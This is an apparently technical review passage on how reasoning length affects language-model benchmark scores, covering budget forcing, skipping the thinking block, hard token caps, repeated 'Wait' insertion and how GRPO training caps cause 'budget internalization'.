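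"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a model trained for the paper. It was made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to imitate 1,000 solutions written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. In this process, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict a given text, without receiving any reward or attempting problems of its own. s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Blocking the end of its reasoning four times raised the score to 56.7%, but the score had levelled off by six times. Blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

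The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two problems out of 30. On AIME 2025 the same method added three problems, raising the score from 26.7% to 36.7%, while the score on MATH500 stayed between 92% and 93%. With two extensions, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, one problem more than "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, which all gave 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that scores could change significantly between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. Longer reasoning therefore plausibly raises scores, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

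The benefit looks less general in a second version of the model, s1.1, which was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. It scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, and inserting "Wait" once or twice changed neither score. The insertions did add 1 point on MATH500 and 3 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Perhaps the better solutions had already taught the model to do the checking that "Wait" prompts, but this experiment can't confirm that.

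The budget-forcing results for s1-32B show that imitating long solutions can teach a model to make use of longer reasoning, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was turned into s1-32B with no further reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues also gave the original model extra computation by sampling up to 64 answers per question and taking the most common one, but it still scored below s1-32B. Because the budget-forcing results measure the effect of extra tokens on one fixed model, they don't show how much of an RLVR gain comes from length. Measuring that would require budget forcing on a model both before and after RLVR.

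### Skipping the thinking block

If reasoning training works by making models think for longer, removing the long reasoning should remove most of the benefit. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output (distillation). In their NoThinking condition, they prefilled the reasoning part of the response with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The model then went straight to its solution.

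The name is a little misleading, because the model still wrote a chain of thought, in the form of a step-by-step solution, before the final answer. It left out the long search, with false starts and checks, that normally comes before that solution.

With no token cap, NoThinking used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as normal thinking. It matched normal thinking on two tests of formal theorem proving. On the other tests, it was less accurate with one attempt per question but caught up on pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

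Ma and colleagues then used budget forcing to compare the two modes at similar token counts. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500, normal thinking scored higher with one attempt, but NoThinking still did with two or more. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where normal thinking scored higher with one attempt even at low budgets. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the thinking block hardly shortened responses there.

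After 700 tokens, the model may still be trying out approaches with normal thinking, while with NoThinking it may have nearly finished a short solution. The forced answer under normal thinking would then rest on less complete reasoning, so the 22-point gap on AMC 2023 doesn't mean that thinking made the model worse at mathematics.

Another comparison in the study gives more direct evidence of what training adds. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, the trained model scored well above Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture, both with and without its thinking block. Ma and colleagues did not match response lengths in this comparison, so the advantage was not measured at a fixed length.

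### What a hard cap does to long reasoning

Forcing an answer when the budget runs out gives the model a chance to respond, whereas a hard cap cuts it off. A model that reasons at length and answers last can then lose all credit for a nearly complete solution. If another model is equally far along at the cap but stated a provisional answer early and then began checking it, an extractor may find that answer. The score under a hard cap therefore depends on where the answer appears as well as on the length of the text.

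*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Qwen3-8B, which has built-in thinking and non-thinking modes. In both modes, the model had the same cap on total output and always picked the most probable next token. The results below are for the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Cap in tokens | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode | Thinking responses that finished |
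|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

Thinking caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, even though its responses averaged 744 tokens at that cap. A cap well above the average length can still cut off the longest responses.

To break down the thinking score, let *F* be the share of responses that finish within the cap, *c* the accuracy of those that finish and *t* the accuracy of those that don't. Then

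accuracy = *F* × *c* + (1 − *F*) × *t*

At 512 tokens, *c* was 99.0% and *t* was 31.8%, which gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. The match with the measured score is guaranteed, since the formula only splits the responses into two groups. Its use is in working out how many responses have to finish before thinking pays off. If non-thinking accuracy is *n*, the two modes are level when

*F* = (*n* − *t*) / (*c* − *t*)

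With the values at 512 tokens, *F* would have to be about 0.91. This is only a rough guide, because *c* and *t* change with the cap. The 99% accuracy of finished responses is also partly due to selection. The model probably finishes easier questions sooner, so we shouldn't expect the rest to reach 99% with a higher cap. Nie and colleagues tested the formula by using statistics from 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K problems to predict accuracy at different caps, with an average error of about 3.5 points.

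On harder problems, thinking mode overtakes non-thinking mode at a higher token cap. On MATH-500, non-thinking led by 68.4% to 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, and thinking led by 71.0% to 68.6% at 4,096. That 2.4-point lead is smaller than the variation of about 5 points between scores on different hardware, though both of these runs used the same type of processor.

### How fair is the comparison?

Nie and colleagues tried to recover answers from thinking responses that hit the token cap. Their extractor looked for a boxed answer, then for the four hash signs that GSM8K uses, then for the words "Final answer:", and otherwise took the last number in the text. Without this recovery, the thinking score at 512 tokens fell from 56.9% to under 6%. They conclude that cut-off reasoning rarely contains a readable answer, and that the real penalty for thinking mode is even larger than the one they report.

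Their other figures don't support that conclusion very well. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking responses had finished, and 99% of those were right, so an extractor that gives a score below 6% must reject most of the finished responses too. As with box-only extractors, the right answers seem to have been there without the expected marker. Nie and colleagues record a marked final answer in only 0.6% of non-thinking responses at 256 tokens. The same strict extraction would presumably make the non-thinking score very low too, so the comparison with recovery is fairer.

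Nie and colleagues also claim that the gap between the modes grows with model size, but the increase they found probably has more to do with the longer reasoning of the newer model series. At 512 tokens, the gap was 36.2 points for the 8B model, 77.7 for a 9B model and 77.1 for a 27B model. The 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 series and the other two to the later Qwen3.5 series, where the gap was practically the same at both sizes. In a smaller test on 120 problems, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 38.3 points, close to that of the 8B model from the same series. The method of recovering answers also differed, since the 27B model got 32 extra tokens in which to state its answer, while the main 8B results relied on the last number in the text.

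Reasoning that is cut short can still be useful. In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues took 106 MATH-500 problems that the non-thinking mode had not finished within its budget, and cut the thinking off at 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% when they scored these fragments directly, and 35.8% when they passed each fragment to the non-thinking mode and asked it for an answer. The second pass had up to 256 tokens of its own, so some of the 25-point gain may come from extra work in that pass rather than from answers already implicit in the fragments.

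On the full MATH-500 test, a separate answer pass improved scores by 12.2 points with a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, but by 2.2 points with 4,096. This fits the idea that the pass mainly helps by getting answers from unfinished responses, since fewer responses are unfinished at the higher budget.

### Adding "Wait" again and again

The s1 curve flattened after a few extensions. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended reasoning much further, testing three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy rose and then fell for every combination of model and benchmark. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

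Part of the rise in accuracy may not come from adding "Wait". Ghosal and colleagues capped each model's thinking to get lengths below its usual one, so the left side of each curve shows the harm from cutting reasoning short. Only the part beyond the usual length shows the effect of extending reasoning. They also ran an exact-length version, which added "Wait" until the reasoning reached a target between 256 and 16,384 tokens and then ended it. Accuracy again declined as the targets grew.

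Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model of random guessing. Imagine that answers lie along a line and that the model's answers follow a bell curve with variance *v*, centred at a distance *d* from the best answer. The reward is another bell curve, with variance *w*, centred on the best answer. The expected reward is then

exp(−*d*² / (2(*v* + *w*))) / √(2π(*v* + *w*))

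If the model's answers cluster tightly in the wrong place, spreading them out makes some of them land near the best answer. If they spread too far, most land too far away to earn much reward. The reward peaks when *v* + *w* equals *d*². With *d* = 2 and *w* = 1, for example, it is 0.054 when *v* is 0, 0.121 when *v* is 3, and 0.088 when *v* is 15. The centre of the answers never moves, so the model hasn't learned anything about where the best answer is.

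They argue that "Wait" works the same way, and that the gains from extended thinking are therefore an illusion. As evidence, they sampled several answers from their smallest model after each "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied as the thinking got longer.

This fits the pattern but doesn't establish the cause. A model that switches from correct answers to wrong ones would also give more varied answers and score lower. The picture of a line also fits poorly, because an answer of 41 gets no partial credit when the correct answer is 42. "Illusion" seems too strong for the part where accuracy rises. If continuing to reason raises a model's accuracy from 82% to 87%, the model does give the right answer more often, whatever the mechanism.

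### Longer answers without the trained weights

A more direct way to separate the effect of length from that of training is to make a model without reasoning training write as much as a reasoning-trained one. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this as a control in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They copied a block of neighbouring layers from a reasoning-trained model into a general model with the same architecture, without further training. Across six such pairs, this "graft" raised accuracy by 3.2 points on MATH-87 (87 problems from MATH-500), 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. It also tended to make solutions longer, which might have explained the gains.

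To check this, Lee and colleagues took five of the general models without a graft and added "Wait" whenever a response ended before a target length. They used two targets for each model and test, and based them on how much the grafted models wrote. On AIME, the shorter target was close to the grafted model's median length and the longer one was up to 1.5 times that. Averaged over the five models, the accuracies in percent come to:

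| Test | No graft | Forced, shorter | Forced, longer | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-87 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 31.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 23.8 |

On average, forcing the models to write more did almost nothing, while the graft helped on all three tests.

Forcing did better than the graft in some individual cases, though not on average. On MATH-87, the shorter target beat the graft in two Mistral models, by 85.8% to 84.7% in the 8B model and by 88.5% to 88.1% in the 14B model. These differences are about one problem or less, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. On AIME 2024, the 8B Llama model scored 4.2% with forcing and 3.6% with the graft, both below the 5.8% it scored with neither.

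Forcing also made some models perform worse. The 14B Qwen model fell from 70.9% to 64.8% on MATH-87 with the longer target. The 7B Qwen model wrote unrelated text when made to continue, and Lee and colleagues excluded it.

The control has other gaps. Some responses never reached the target because generation stopped for repetition or the model reached its limit on extensions. The reasoning-trained models were also trained differently. The Qwen and Llama models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Only the three Mistral models were trained with reinforcement learning, but this followed supervised fine-tuning and was combined with further training on preferences, so even their results don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

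### Switching thinking off does not fix the length

How much a model writes in non-thinking mode depends heavily on the question, so switching to that mode does not by itself control for length. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged about 150 tokens on GSM8K and roughly 600 to 700 on MATH-500.

*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,677 tokens on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 11,578 with thinking on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model without a thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens on the same problems. The two models differ in generation and training, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 4,677 and 1,729 tokens to reasoning that carries over from the thinking mode. But another language model, used as a judge, found implicit reasoning in nearly all the non-thinking responses it checked, so they weren't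 simply longer direct answers.

The same study tries to separate the thinking and non-thinking modes by giving each its own weights in part of every layer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on an earlier study's recipe, this cut a 4B model's non-thinking responses on AIME 2024 from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and raised accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. That is still long for a mode meant to answer directly, so comparisons of models with thinking "off" still need to report how much each model wrote.

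### What forced text can tell us

When an evaluator cuts reasoning short, everything before the cut is the model's own text, so forced answers show how often the model has a usable answer by that point. They don't show how well the model could do if it had planned for the limit from the start. For example, forcing the model that Zavidnyi and colleagues started with to answer at 4,000 tokens would not have shown how far it could adapt to that cap through training.

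Skipping the thinking block can show that a model doesn't need a long search for a particular question, but not that training on long reasoning was unnecessary, because the same training produced the weights that write the short solution. A poor score is also ambiguous. The model may do badly because it has rarely seen a response with no thinking in it and an inserted sentence saying that the thinking is done.

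Adding "Wait" has a different problem, because the word suggests that something is wrong. If accuracy rises, the model can make use of more tokens, but a drop could come from the extra length or from the word prompting the model to abandon a correct answer. The decline that Ghosal and colleagues found therefore doesn't mean that a longer solution is worse when a model writes it unprompted. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues can't rule out that the grafted models benefit from their own longer solutions. Cutting those solutions to the general models' usual length would be a better test.

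Evaluators can limit length without adding text the model didn't write by sampling many responses and keeping only those under a length limit. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with s1-32B on AIME 2024. For a limit of 3,500 thinking tokens, they needed 655 tries on average to get one response short enough. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, the opposite of what they had found with budget forcing. Their explanation, much like the one in *Re²*, is that the longer responses were more often ones that had started badly. Unlike budget forcing, this method doesn't test what happens when the same attempt gets more or fewer tokens.

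## The same token budget before and after training

Budget forcing on one model shows how much extra tokens help that model. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to compare the trained model with its own starting model at the same token budget, and preferably at several budgets, because the result can change with the budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this for three small models: Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

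All three models could already reason at length before the experiment. With an ample token budget on AIME, Qwen averaged about 27,300 tokens per problem, Gemma 6,900 and Nemotron 6,100. The results therefore apply to further reinforcement learning on such models, and less to a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a model that did not already write long reasoning.

### One model at six budgets

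The team trained each model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems. They capped responses at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen and 1,000 or 2,000 for the other two models, far below each model's usual response length on AIME. A response that reached the cap without an answer earned no reward. They trained each of the six combinations of model and cap with three random seeds, then tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with three answers per problem.

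To get scores at many budgets, they let the models write up to 65,536 tokens and then applied shorter limits to the saved responses. An answer counts at a given budget if it is correct and ends within that budget. A model's score therefore can't fall as the budget grows. These are the Qwen results in percent, averaged over the three runs for the trained models:

| Budget in tokens | Starting model | Trained with 4,000 cap | Trained with 8,000 cap | Gain with 4,000 cap |
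|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 | +17.2 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 | +34.8 |
| 8,000 | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 | +36.5 |
| 16,000 | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 | +8.7 |
| 32,000 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 | −17.4 |
| 64,000 | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | −30.2 |

The same training run produced a gain of 35 points or a loss of 30, depending on the token budget. A team that tested only at the training cap would report a large gain. The trained model stopped improving at larger budgets because it used almost none of the extra tokens.

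All 18 runs showed a gain at the training cap and a loss at the largest budget. Gemma, trained with a 1,000-token cap, gained 10.9 points at 1,000 tokens and lost 24.8 at 16,000. The corresponding figures for Nemotron were 23.3 and 25.4. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this "budget internalization", meaning that a limit meant only to save computing during training becomes part of how the model behaves afterwards.

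The effect doesn't depend on training with mathematics problems. When the team trained on puzzles from 104 generator programs instead, Qwen gained 31.1 points on AIME at 4,000 tokens and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2,000-token cap but lost 10.6 at 16,000, so a model can lose accuracy at large budgets without gaining much at small ones.

### How much of the gain is finishing in time

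With a 4,000-token limit, the starting Qwen model failed mainly because it ran out of tokens before finishing. The team found that all of its AIME responses hit the limit, compared with 22% of the trained model's. The starting model still scored 1.1%, presumably because that score comes from a different sample of responses. A fairer test would ask the starting model for its best answer when it reaches the limit.

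The team did this with budget forcing, which allowed 120 extra tokens for the answer on AIME. With the same total of 4,216 tokens, budget forcing raised the starting model's AIME score from 0.6% to 9.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the score from 4.0% to 60.3%.

The last column of the table shows how much of each gain remains, calculated as the trained model's score minus the starting model's score with forced answers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

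| Test, model and training cap | Trained model | Starting model, cut off | Starting model, forced | Reported gain | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen, 4,000 | 35.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| AIME, Qwen, 8,000 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 21.7 | 42.4 | 28.5 |
| AIME, Gemma, 1,000 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| AIME, Gemma, 2,000 | 15.9 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 14.8 | −1.9 |
| AIME, Nemotron, 2,000 | 35.9 | 23.3 | 30.6 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
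| GPQA, Qwen, 4,000 | 67.2 | 3.7 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 6.9 |
| GPQA, Qwen, 8,000 | 73.1 | 30.3 | 66.8 | 42.8 | 6.2 |

About three quarters of Qwen's AIME gain remains at 4,000 tokens and two thirds at 8,000. On GPQA, only about a ninth of the gain at 4,000 tokens remains, so almost all of it came from answering before the limit. Part of this difference arises because GPQA questions have four options, so a guess is right about a quarter of the time, while a guess on AIME is almost never right. But 60% is far above guessing, so the starting model must often have worked out the science answer, or most of it, well before it would have stopped.

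Gemma's gain at 2,000 tokens disappears, which means that forcing an answer helped this model as much as the training did. The −1.9 amounts to about three answers out of 180, too few to be evidence of harm.

The remaining gains are probably somewhat underestimated, because the team forced answers only from the starting model. The trained Qwen model also ran out of tokens 22% of the time with a 4,000-token budget, and the trained Nemotron model did so 37% of the time with 2,000. Forcing answers in those cases would presumably have added some correct ones.

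The training looks better when the models are compared at the same average response length instead of the same cap. With no effective limit, the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens scored 48.1% and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The starting model with forced answers scored 21.7% at an average of 8,100 tokens, and needed an average of 14,300, nearly three times as many as the trained model, to reach 45.6%. At about 5,000 tokens, the fixed-length gain should therefore be at least 26 points, unless the starting model does better with fewer tokens than it did at 8,100.

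At nearly equal average lengths, the Nemotron version trained at 2,000 tokens scored 46.3% (1,970 tokens), and the starting model with forced answers scored 30.6% (1,940 tokens). The gain is nearly 16 points, compared with only 5 under a 2,000-token cap, because matching the average lets the trained model spend more than 2,000 tokens on a hard problem. For Gemma, the trained model scored 20.6% at 1,900 tokens and the starting model scored 17.8% at 2,060, a gain of under 3 points. So for two of the three models, training did more than help them answer within the token limit, but for Gemma it's hard to tell.

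### Making the trained model continue

The loss at large budgets may occur because the trained model has learned to stop early, even though it can still reason at length. If so, making it continue should restore the lost accuracy.

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens. They discarded its final answer and inserted "Wait" up to four times to extend its reasoning. With a 64,000-token budget, its responses grew by about 2,600 tokens on average, but its AIME score didn't change. With a 4,000-token budget, the insertions lowered the score by 36.1 points, presumably because they pushed answers past the limit.

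They conclude that training compressed the reasoning and didn't merely teach the model to stop early. The result does rule out recovering the 30 points with a little more thinking. But even with 2,600 tokens added to its 5,000, the trained model writes less than a third of the starting model's usual 27,000. The added text also came from repeated prompts to doubt a finished answer, which isn't how the starting model uses its tokens. This test doesn't show whether the trained model would do better if it wrote a long solution without such prompts.

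### Why a training cap lowers scores above it

The loss could arise from the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question. One finishes correctly after 5,000 tokens, and the other seven are still unfinished at the 8,000-token cap. The mean reward is 1/8, so the finished answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. Some of those seven might have reached the right answer by 12,000 tokens, but training still makes all their tokens less probable. Much of that text is presumably the exploring and checking that the starting model relies on when it has a larger token budget.

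To test such explanations, the team changed one part of the Qwen training at a time, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the difference in AIME score from the starting model. That model scored 9.2% with 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000.

| Training | Change at 8,000 | Change at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
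| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Truncated answers left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for nearing the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Truncated answers forced, then scored | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No division by response length (Dr. GRPO) | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak pull towards the starting model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong pull towards the starting model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
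| Imitation of naturally short solutions | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitation of solutions cut short | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and most of the underlying scores have 95% intervals of about ±10 points. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but large ones are still informative. None of the nine reinforcement-learning runs scored above the starting model at 64,000 tokens, so they provide no sign of improved reasoning at that budget.

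The starting model failed to finish within 8,000 tokens on 24% of its GSM8K responses, 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Training on GSM8K did much less damage at large budgets, which fits the idea that truncation causes the loss. However, the starting model already solves 92% of GSM8K when it has enough room, so many of its groups of answers would be entirely correct and provide no training signal. The GSM8K run may therefore have changed the model less in every respect. And training on the hardest set, Nemotron-RL-Math-v2, did about the same damage as training on DeepScaleR, despite more truncation.

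The GSM8K run still helped well beyond its cap. At 16,000 tokens it scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 34.2% for the starting model.

Leaving truncated answers out of the update removes the penalty for long reasoning, but most of the loss remained. This makes sense because answers must still end within 8,000 tokens to earn a reward. Adding DAPO's length penalty, which grows over the last 512 tokens before the cap, seemed to make the loss slightly worse.

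Forcing an answer from each truncated response during training, and rewarding correct answers, removed almost all of the loss, but it also removed the gain. Long reasoning could now earn a reward, so training put little pressure on the model to finish early, and the test at 8,000 tokens still counted unfinished answers as wrong. Testing this model at 8,000 tokens with forced answers could show whether its reasoning improved in a way that the ordinary test can't detect.

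Many reinforcement-learning methods penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' token probabilities differ. The standard runs here used β = 0. A weight of 0.001 changed little, while 0.01 cut the loss at 64,000 tokens to 8.6 points and nearly halved the gain at 8,000. The penalty therefore seems to limit how much the model changes overall, without separating useful changes from harmful ones.

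The last two rows show the results of fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, without a reward, instead of using reinforcement learning. One set contained solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the other, the team cut longer attempts at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the attempts whose answer was correct. Training on the first set did not lower the score at large budgets, while training on the second lowered it by 38.4 points. Budget internalization therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning.

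Zavidnyi and colleagues say that the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ends naturally. That seems too strong, because a question the model solves within 4,000 tokens is probably easier than one that takes more. The damage from imitating the cut solutions also looks a little different from the damage after standard GRPO, where the score levelled off at 56.5% by 16,000 tokens. After imitation, the score kept rising, from 18.5% at 8,000 tokens to 40.4% at 64,000.

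Together, the runs suggest that the main influence is which response lengths get rewarded or imitated. They don't show whether the model represents the cap in some way or has simply become more likely to write short responses. All the models are also small, with at most four to five billion active parameters, and the team tried only algorithms in the GRPO family.

### GRPO's length bias

Dr. GRPO, in the same table, tests whether the algorithm itself could explain longer responses. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, which effectively divides the response's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a push of −0.5/100 = −0.005 in the short answer and −0.5/1,000 = −0.0005 in the long one. GRPO therefore discourages each token of the long answer one-tenth as much, so wrong answers can grow longer over many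 updates.

The division has the opposite effect for correct answers. It reinforces each token in a short answer more strongly than each token in a long one, which favours brevity.

Liu and colleagues proposed correcting this bias with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed number instead. If that number is 8,000, every token in both wrong answers gets −0.0000625. The long answer counts ten times as much in total as the short one because it has ten times as many tokens.

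Budget internalization does not seem to come from the length bias of ordinary GRPO, which favors short correct answers. When Zavidnyi and colleagues divided the training loss by the 8,000-token cap instead of by response length, the gain at 8,000 tokens and the drop at 64,000 hardly changed.

This is probably because a response that hits the cap is 8,000 tokens long, so dividing by its length gives the same result as dividing by the cap. Dr. GRPO changes the weight of finished responses but discourages truncated ones as strongly as before, and they still earn no reward. So the bias may well affect response length in runs where few answers hit the cap, but it doesn't explain the loss here.

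### Longer answers to questions already solved

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers where there is no accuracy left to gain. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly in every sample before training. GRPO gets no training signal from these questions, but the responses to them still grew longer during training, whether or not the questions were in the training set. Supervised fine-tuning starting from the same model had a similar effect.

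They also counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning. These became more frequent on hard questions and, to a lesser extent, on easy ones. They attribute this to the model using one set of weights for both, so that a habit that helps on hard questions carries over to easy ones. The evidence is only a correlation, since the counts and lengths rose together and the analysis didn't change one to see its effect on the other. Whatever the cause, the added length on easy questions can't have raised accuracy, because the answers were already right, so the total increase in response length is a poor guide to how much of a gain depends on length.

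This seems to conflict with the Qwen runs, in which responses shrank from 27,000 tokens to 5,000. The cap on response length during training probably explains much of the difference. Training mainly rewards responses that finish early when most hit the cap, but responses can grow if most end well below it.

### Shorter answers and higher scores

Wu and colleagues tried to stop the unnecessary growth with a rule that applies only when all of a model's responses to a question are correct. The rule cuts off any response at three standard deviations above the mean length of those responses. If the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 300, a response of 2,500 tokens is cut at 1,900. The cut usually removes the final answer, so the program now marks the response wrong, and the question provides a training signal against excess length. The rule affected fewer than 0.5% of responses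 in a training run on the smallest model.

They applied it to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the largest with 32 billion parameters. As in the Qwen experiments, they used GRPO and the DeepScaleR problems, with some additions to stabilise training. Every model had a budget of 32,768 tokens at test time. The results are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per problem, with the average response length in brackets.

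| Model size | Starting model | Trained with 4,000 cap | Trained with 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% (15,498) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
| 7B | 55.1% (13,088) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32B | 72.4% (10,299) | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

With the 8,000-token cap, the 1.5B model gained 22 points while using a third as many tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. Finishing more of its responses might explain some of it, because the starting model averaged 15,498 tokens, which suggests that many of its responses ran to the limit or close to it. The 32B model gained 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and less than a point on AIME 2024, which is too little to count as an improvement on 30 problems. It at least kept its accuracy while using well under half the tokens.

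Most of the shortening came from the rest of the training, not the new rule. Without the rule, the 1.5B model still reached 51.5%, with an average of 6,879 tokens. The rule saved about 1,700 tokens with no clear change in accuracy.

The 7B and 32B models are larger than the ones that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested, but the study uses different starting models, an extra rule and a single budget at test time, so it isn't a replication. Its results still complicate the idea that a tight cap always reduces what a model can do with more tokens. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the 1.5B model gained 13 points, the 7B model stayed level and the 32B model lost 7 points.

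The ratio of the cap to the starting model's usual response length doesn't explain this pattern. A 4,000-token cap is about 26% of the 1.5B model's average on AIME 2024 and about 39% of the 32B model's, yet the 32B model lost more. For Qwen3.5-4B, the 8,000-token cap was about 30% of its average, and it lost 25 points. The two models with large losses both scored above 70% before training and wrote long responses, so they had more long, successful reasoning to lose. The 1.5B model was wrong 70% of the time despite its long responses, so training could remove much of that text with little loss of accuracy. This is only a plausible reading of a few models, but it would explain why the same cap can help one model and harm another.

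Other methods for shortening answers sometimes lower scores. Wu and colleagues list ten other trained versions of the 7B model, with some scores copied from earlier papers. All ten wrote less than the starting model on AIME 2024, but six also scored lower. These methods typically add a reward term that directly favours short answers, which can conflict with the reward for correct answers.

### How long the cap should be

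If a cap is too tight, the model may learn very little. The reason is that GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers to the same question. If each of *G* answers has probability *q* of being right within the cap, the probability of a mix is

1 − *q*^*G* − (1 − *q*)^*G*

With eight answers, this probability is over 99% when *q* is one half but only about 8% when *q* is 1%. Most questions therefore give no signal when the cap is too tight.

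Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express the tightness of a cap as a ratio. Let *H* be the cap and *T* the number of tokens that the starting model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. The relative budget is

ξ = *H* / E[*T*]

where E[*T*] is the average of *T*. If the model needs 4,000 tokens on average and the cap is 6,000, ξ is 1.5. Their theory predicts that learning needs an enormous number of samples when ξ is far below 1, is most efficient when ξ is around 1, and brings smaller and smaller improvements as ξ grows further.

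Wachi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO under different token caps. Accuracy after training was negligible when ξ was far below 1, rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. This agrees with the theory, but the curve shows the trained models' scores, not their gains. If the tests used the same caps as training, the untrained models would also have scored close to zero at the tightest caps. The theory also assumes a larger reward for earlier solutions, whereas the usual reward is 1 for any correct answer within the cap. They leave that case as an open problem.

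Qwen3.5-4B learned a great deal under a cap of 8,000 tokens, even though its median response on the DeepScaleR problems was about 19,000 tokens. This isn't necessarily a counterexample, because *T* stops at the first correct solution, and a response can continue long after that. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, describes an earlier finding that the first solution in a response is usually the one that provides the correct answer, and that later checks add little. The relative budget may therefore have been much higher than the response lengths suggest. The easier problems, which an average hides, can also provide a signal even when the typical problem doesn't.

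A cap that lets a model learn quickly may not preserve what it can do with a larger budget. The theory describes learning under the cap, but the performance losses in the Qwen runs appeared at budgets far above it. A higher cap seems to limit the damage. In a separate experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with caps of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and stated the cap in the prompt. When tested with room for 64,000 tokens and no stated limit, the trained models scored 52.2% and 65.0% on AIME, respectively, compared with 76.1% for the starting model.

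### Models trained to follow a stated length

Another option is to let the user choose the length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model both to answer correctly and to keep to a length given in the prompt. The resulting model, also called L1, can trade accuracy against computation on request. They report that a version with 1.5 billion parameters surpasses GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, when both reason at the same length.

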